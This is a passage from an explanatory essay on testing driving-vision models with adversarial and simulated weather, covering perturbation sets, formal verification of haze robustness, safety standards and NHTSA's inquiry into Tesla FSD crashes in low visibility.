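No published study appears to compare optimized weather with photographs of real bad weather taken at the same place, with the same camera, at a known visibility. One obstacle is that real datasets usually lack visibility labels, according to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), and many are small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions that Foggy Driving, a well-known test set, has 101 images. A model that got all 101 right could still fail on up to 3% of such images, which is sixty times the rate of one in 2,000 in the example above.

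The comparison would also need to account for the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a team has 200 places photographed in clear air and in real fog, and the model fails on 20 of the foggy photographs. Optimized fog of the same visibility makes it fail on 160 of the clear ones. If 16 of the 20 real failures are among those 160, the overlap is no better than chance, because the attack succeeds on 80% of all the places. The team would learn more by recording the smallest ε at which the search succeeds for each place, and checking whether the places with the lowest values are the ones where the model fails in real fog.

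## What plausible and implausible worst cases can prove about safety

A weather attack either finds an image that makes the model fail, or it stops without finding one. The safety implications of either result depend on how the attack's images overlap with real ones. For one scene, let R be the set of all images a camera could record in the weather the system has to handle, and let S be the attack's perturbation set for a clear photograph of that scene.

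| | The model is right on every image in S | The model fails on some image in S |
|---|---|---|
| S contains all of R | It is right in all the real weather | Unknown, because the failing image may lie outside R |
| S lies inside R | It is right in part of the real weather | It fails in real weather |
| S and R overlap partly | It is right in the overlap, but the rest of R is untested | Unknown until someone shows that the failing image lies in R |

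To prove that a model is safe, a tester needs a set of images that includes every possible one, even if it also includes impossible ones. Proving that the model is unsafe requires a set with no impossible images. The ImageNet-UA fog suits neither purpose well. It ignores distance, so a failure may come from an impossible image, and nobody has shown that the set includes the fog of a real street, which thickens abruptly wherever the distance jumps.

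A set can also be too broad. Suppose a tester gives every pixel its own transmission, anywhere in the range that real fog with at least 100 m visibility would produce. For the dark car (brightness 0.20) and the road (0.40), both 50 m away, that range is 0.22 to 1. If the atmospheric light is 0.90, a transmission of 0.43 over the car and 0.60 over the road gives both a brightness of 0.60, and the car disappears. No model or person could detect the car in that image. A useful set needs a limit on how fast the fog's density may change across the picture, loose enough to admit real turbulence but tight enough to keep the car visible.

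A test belongs in the last row of the table if its renderer leaves out weather effects such as sun glare, wet roads or drops on the lens. The table also describes only a single scene, and passing on a thousand scenes gives only sample evidence about the next one.

### How much a failed search is worth

A search can miss failures, so it can't establish the claims in the "right on every image" column. If it finds no failures, that is still evidence that S contains none, and a better search gives stronger evidence.

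Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that S contains a failure for a given scene. If its search finds existing failures 90% of the time and comes back empty, the chance drops to 9%. If the search finds only half of them, the chance drops to 33%. (These numbers are invented, and teams rarely know how good their search is.)

Experience with pixel noise suggests that early searches are often weak. Gilmer and colleagues cite later attacks that showed 18 proposed defenses to be less robust than originally reported. They also describe a warning sign, "hardness inversion", in which a model scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This is easy to check for weather. Random fogs belong to the same set as optimized ones, so if a model does better in optimized fog than in random fog, the search is broken. The search is also broken if accuracy rises as ε grows and the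 larger set includes the smaller one.

### Proof over a small set

Formal verification replaces the search with a mathematical proof about the whole set. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied it to uniform haze, which they draw as

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

where C is a fixed haze color. This is the fog formula with ε = 1 − t and the same transmission everywhere, a fair model for a picture filled by one traffic sign. Here ε does convert to visibility, because an object at distance d has a visibility of about 3·d/(−ln(1 − ε)). For a sign 50 m away, ε = 0.5 means about 216 m.

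The proof works for networks built from simple units that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so a program can reason about it exactly. Paterson and colleagues give a program called Marabou two conditions:

1. The input is the photograph with some haze ε between 0 and p.
2. The network scores some wrong label at least as high as the right one.

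If Marabou shows that no ε satisfies both conditions, no haze up to p can change the answer. Otherwise, it returns a haze that changes the answer.

Paterson and colleagues compared formal proof with ordinary testing. On 30 photographs of speed-limit signs, both methods gave the same limit on ε every time. They disagreed on a picture of a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Testing suggested that one network could classify the picture correctly up to ε = 0.365, but the verifier Marabou found an error at ε = 0.0723.

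| Haze ε | Label given to the truck |
|---|---|
| 0.050 | Truck |
| 0.0723 to 0.15 | Automobile |
| 0.18 and 0.20 | Truck |
| 0.365 | Bird |

The test missed the first error because it used a binary search, which assumes more haze is always worse. It tried 0.5, where the network failed, then 0.25, where the network was right, and afterward searched only between those values. If the truck were 50 m away, the network would misread it at 2 km visibility, read it correctly again by about 760 m, and fail again at about 330 m. A plain sweep in steps of 0.01 would have caught this error, but it could still miss errors that fall entirely between steps, which only a proof can rule out.

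Paterson and colleagues also show that a network's resistance to pixel noise is a poor predictor of its resistance to haze. For one speed-limit sign, two networks tolerated the same amount of noise, 0.002 per color value, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

The proofs are severely limited. The networks are small, and the one that misclassified the truck correctly classifies only about 49% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The proofs cover haze of one fixed color. Paterson and colleagues only tested blur and contrast, and they left raindrops on the lens to future work.

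Some extensions are easy in principle. If the haze brightness C is unknown but lies between a and b, the product v = ε·C can be a second variable with a·ε ≤ v ≤ b·ε, and every condition stays linear. Camera shake is also linear if the kernel is interpolated linearly between no blur and full smear. Brückner and Lomuscio (2024) verified networks against camera shake and other blurs in roughly this way in *Verification of Neural Networks against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*. Fog is harder when the scene has many distances, because the transmission at each distance is a different curved function of β, and the verifier has to enclose each curve between straight lines.

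The computation needed for verification grows quickly with the number of variables, so the easiest sets to verify are those with a few settings, where a thorough sweep already comes close to the answer. Searches are least trustworthy for the fog with 66,000 offsets, and a proof would help most there, but the method in *DeepCert* is far from able to verify a large classifier exactly over that set. A proof over uniform haze also doesn't cover patchy fog.

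### Who would choose the weather?

Security is one of several reasons researchers have given for optimizing weather. Gilmer and colleagues want anyone who claims a security benefit to describe a realistic attacker and what that attacker can do. They point out that someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of designing a subtle pattern of stickers. Similarly, a vandal who can reach the camera can cover the lens with mud instead of optimizing fog.

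Adversarial fog does fit one kind of attacker, someone who can alter a satellite image file before it reaches an automated system. If an analyst also looks at the image, obvious tampering would raise suspicion, but a thin veil of cloud might not. The fog therefore has to look believable but doesn't have to be physically possible. Such an attack could be a real security finding, but it would be weak evidence of how the system handles satellite images of real fog.

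Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the model gets wrong. Weather can produce such inputs without an attacker. A defense that improves results in optimized fog but makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures is therefore worse than no defense when nobody is attacking. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, disagrees with part of this. He argues that an ordinary test set doesn't necessarily reflect the conditions of use, and that some errors matter more because an attacker can find and repeat them easily. He proposes weighting the scores on attacked and ordinary inputs by how often an attacker is likely to be present. In his example with pixel noise, one defended model is worth using only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs.

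The same calculation applies to the ImageNet-UA scores reported earlier, where noise training lowered ResNet-50's score by 12.0 points with random settings and raised it by 12.3 points with optimized ones. If a share q of pictures has optimized settings, the noise-trained and ordinary models tie when 12.0·(1 − q) = 12.3·q, which gives q = 49%. Without an attacker, q is close to zero and the ordinary model is the better choice. Most of the effects behind these scores aren't weather, so the break-even point for a camera in winter would differ, but the ordinary model would probably still be the better choice without an attacker.

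Kang and colleagues defend their fog differently, calling robustness to bad weather a safety-critical priority for autonomous vehicles and adversarial fog a "more rigorous stress-test" than random fog. It is more rigorous than random fog from the same renderer, since a model that passes on the whole set also passes on every random draw from it. But engineering stress tests usually also rely on heavier loads being harder to bear than lighter ones. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will normally hold 40, so an unrealistic load can prove that a realistic one is safe. Optimized fog can't provide the same proof because real fog isn't a weaker version of it, and the truck in *DeepCert* shows that even plain haze doesn't always get harder for a model as it thickens.

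When a bridge fails an overload test, the load at which it breaks gives its safety margin. A fog score of a few percent at one ε doesn't give a margin in any unit a road engineer could use. This matters little for ImageNet-UA's main purpose, comparing defenses, and Kang and colleagues don't claim that it gives an exhaustive guarantee.

In *Distracting Downpour*, Schmalfuss and colleagues concede that manipulating real weather is "clearly impossible". They defend their attack as an assessment under worst-case weather, and as more realistic than pixel noise. The comparison with pixel noise is fair, since their flakes have positions in space and disappear behind objects. But the error that a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst case in S, so it can't give a safety engineer the upper limit they would want on the harm from real snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues add that the changes can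 be large without looking adversarial. That would matter if an attacker had to fool an observer, but they have already conceded that no attacker can manipulate real weather.

### What a safety argument needs

Safety engineers start from a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker says it is meant to work, such as highways in daylight with at least 150 m visibility. Fog with 60 m visibility is outside that domain. The maker doesn't have to show that the system detects cars in such fog, but does have to show that it notices the fog and responds safely, by slowing down or handing over to the driver. If an attack's limit can't be converted to visibility, engineers can't tell whether the attack is inside or outside the domain.

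ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. Engineers who follow it look for the specific conditions in a driving scenario that set off hazardous behavior, called triggering conditions. They classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and they must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level.

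An optimized fog can help find unknown triggering conditions. If a search finds a fog in which a detector misses a car, an engineer can describe the image in ordinary quantities, such as a dark car 40 m away, 90 m visibility and a bright sky, and then apply the re-rendering test described earlier. If the detector misses the car in many new random fogs with the same quantities, the engineer has a candidate triggering condition, which a test with a real camera in real fog could confirm. If the detector finds the car in all of them, the search has not identified a driving condition that anyone could describe or avoid.

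Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers derive safety requirements for a learned component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, justify the data they use, and assemble evidence that the component meets the requirements. A limit such as ε = 0.5 isn't such a requirement, because nobody derived it from a hazard.

Stopping distance gives a better safety requirement. A car at 54 km/h that reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in about 38 m. In fog with 100 m visibility, a third of the light from a dark car 38 m ahead reaches the camera, and that car differs from the road by about 16 steps out of 255. A detector can reasonably be required to see it. At 108 km/h the stopping distance is 120 m, where the difference is only 1.4 steps. Robustness training will not make up for that, so the requirement has to limit the speed. These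 figures also determine the perturbation set for testing the detector at 54 km/h, which is real distances up to about 40 m and visibility of 100 m or more.

An optimized fog can't establish the probabilities in a safety argument, which require weather frequencies and the failure-rate methods described earlier. A high score against an adversarial search can't either, because it doesn't show how often the untested conditions occur.

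### Crashes in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires an attentive driver. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation after a 2021 Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Three other incidents involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com article. The investigation covers sun glare, fog, airborne dust and similar causes of poor visibility.

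In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, including the pedestrian's death. The analysis centers on a function Tesla calls degradation detection, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla changed the function after the fatal crash, but Jalopnik reports that the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

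In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on August 12, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays reporting by the American site Electrek. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us". The requests also cover a 2024 change that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The analysis was still open that autumn, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on October 13. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was active in that crash or linked it to poor visibility, so it doesn't belong with the nine.

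The case shows how a weather attack can miss the relevant failure. Brownish fog might roughly represent dust, but none of the fog, rain, snow and blur attacks described so far simulates a low sun shining into the lens, so a model could pass them all without being tested in glare. NHTSA also describes the triggers as "common roadway conditions", so searching for rare patterns isn't the obvious way to find them. Driving or rendering the same road at many visibility levels and sun angles would be more direct.

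The crashes also involved two failures together, a missed vehicle and a missing or late warning. An attack that only makes the detector fail reproduces just the first. If the detector fails at 60 m visibility but the car had already warned the driver at 150 m and slowed down, the missed detection may be harmless. Images are more dangerous when the detector fails and the warning function also reports clear vision. An optimizer could search for such images by adding the warning score to its loss, but the resulting fogs would need the same checks as any others.

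Nine crashes aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labeling may have led to under-reporting, and the calculation would also require the number of hours the cars drove in glare, fog and dust.

### What a report of a weather attack should state

For its result to count in a safety argument, a report of a weather attack should contain at least the following:

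- **The claim.** A report of failures should argue that its images lie inside the real conditions. A report of a pass should argue that its set contains them, and list the parts of the operational design domain that it leaves out.
- **The limits in physical units.** Visibility in meters, rain rate in millimeters per hour, exposure time and speed are all usable. The report should also state how many variables the optimizer controls and where the distances in the scene come from.
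- **Random weather at the same settings.** The random baseline should use the same renderer and computing budget. For each failure, the report should state how many fresh random patterns at the same visibility or rain rate also cause it.
- **The strength of the search.** This includes steps, restarts and access to gradients, and whether the score falls as the set grows. Where a verifier or a full sweep is feasible, its result should stand next to the search's.
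- **Human recognition of the attacked pictures.** Errors on pictures in which people can't see the object either should be counted separately.
- **The number of independent scenes,** with errors on the clear photographs excluded.
- **What the whole system did.** The report should say how long each miss lasted, whether the system warned the driver or slowed down, and which software version it ran.
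- **Any confirmation in real weather,** even if it consists of a handful of photographs at measured visibility.

A usable result might look like this example, which uses invented numbers. A team tested a detector on 400 daytime street scenes with measured distances, sweeping over uniform fog with visibility from 100 m to 1 km. The detector missed a car within 40 m in 7 scenes. People still saw the car in 6 of them, and in 4 of those 6, the miss lasted more than a second and the system gave no warning. The team recreated 2 of the 4 in real fog at about 110 m visibility, and the detector missed the car in one. The sweep didn't cover glare, wet roads, patchy fog or drops on the lens. An engineer could add the one confirmed scene to the list of known hazardous scenarios, schedule tests for the other three, and identify which conditions still need their own tests.
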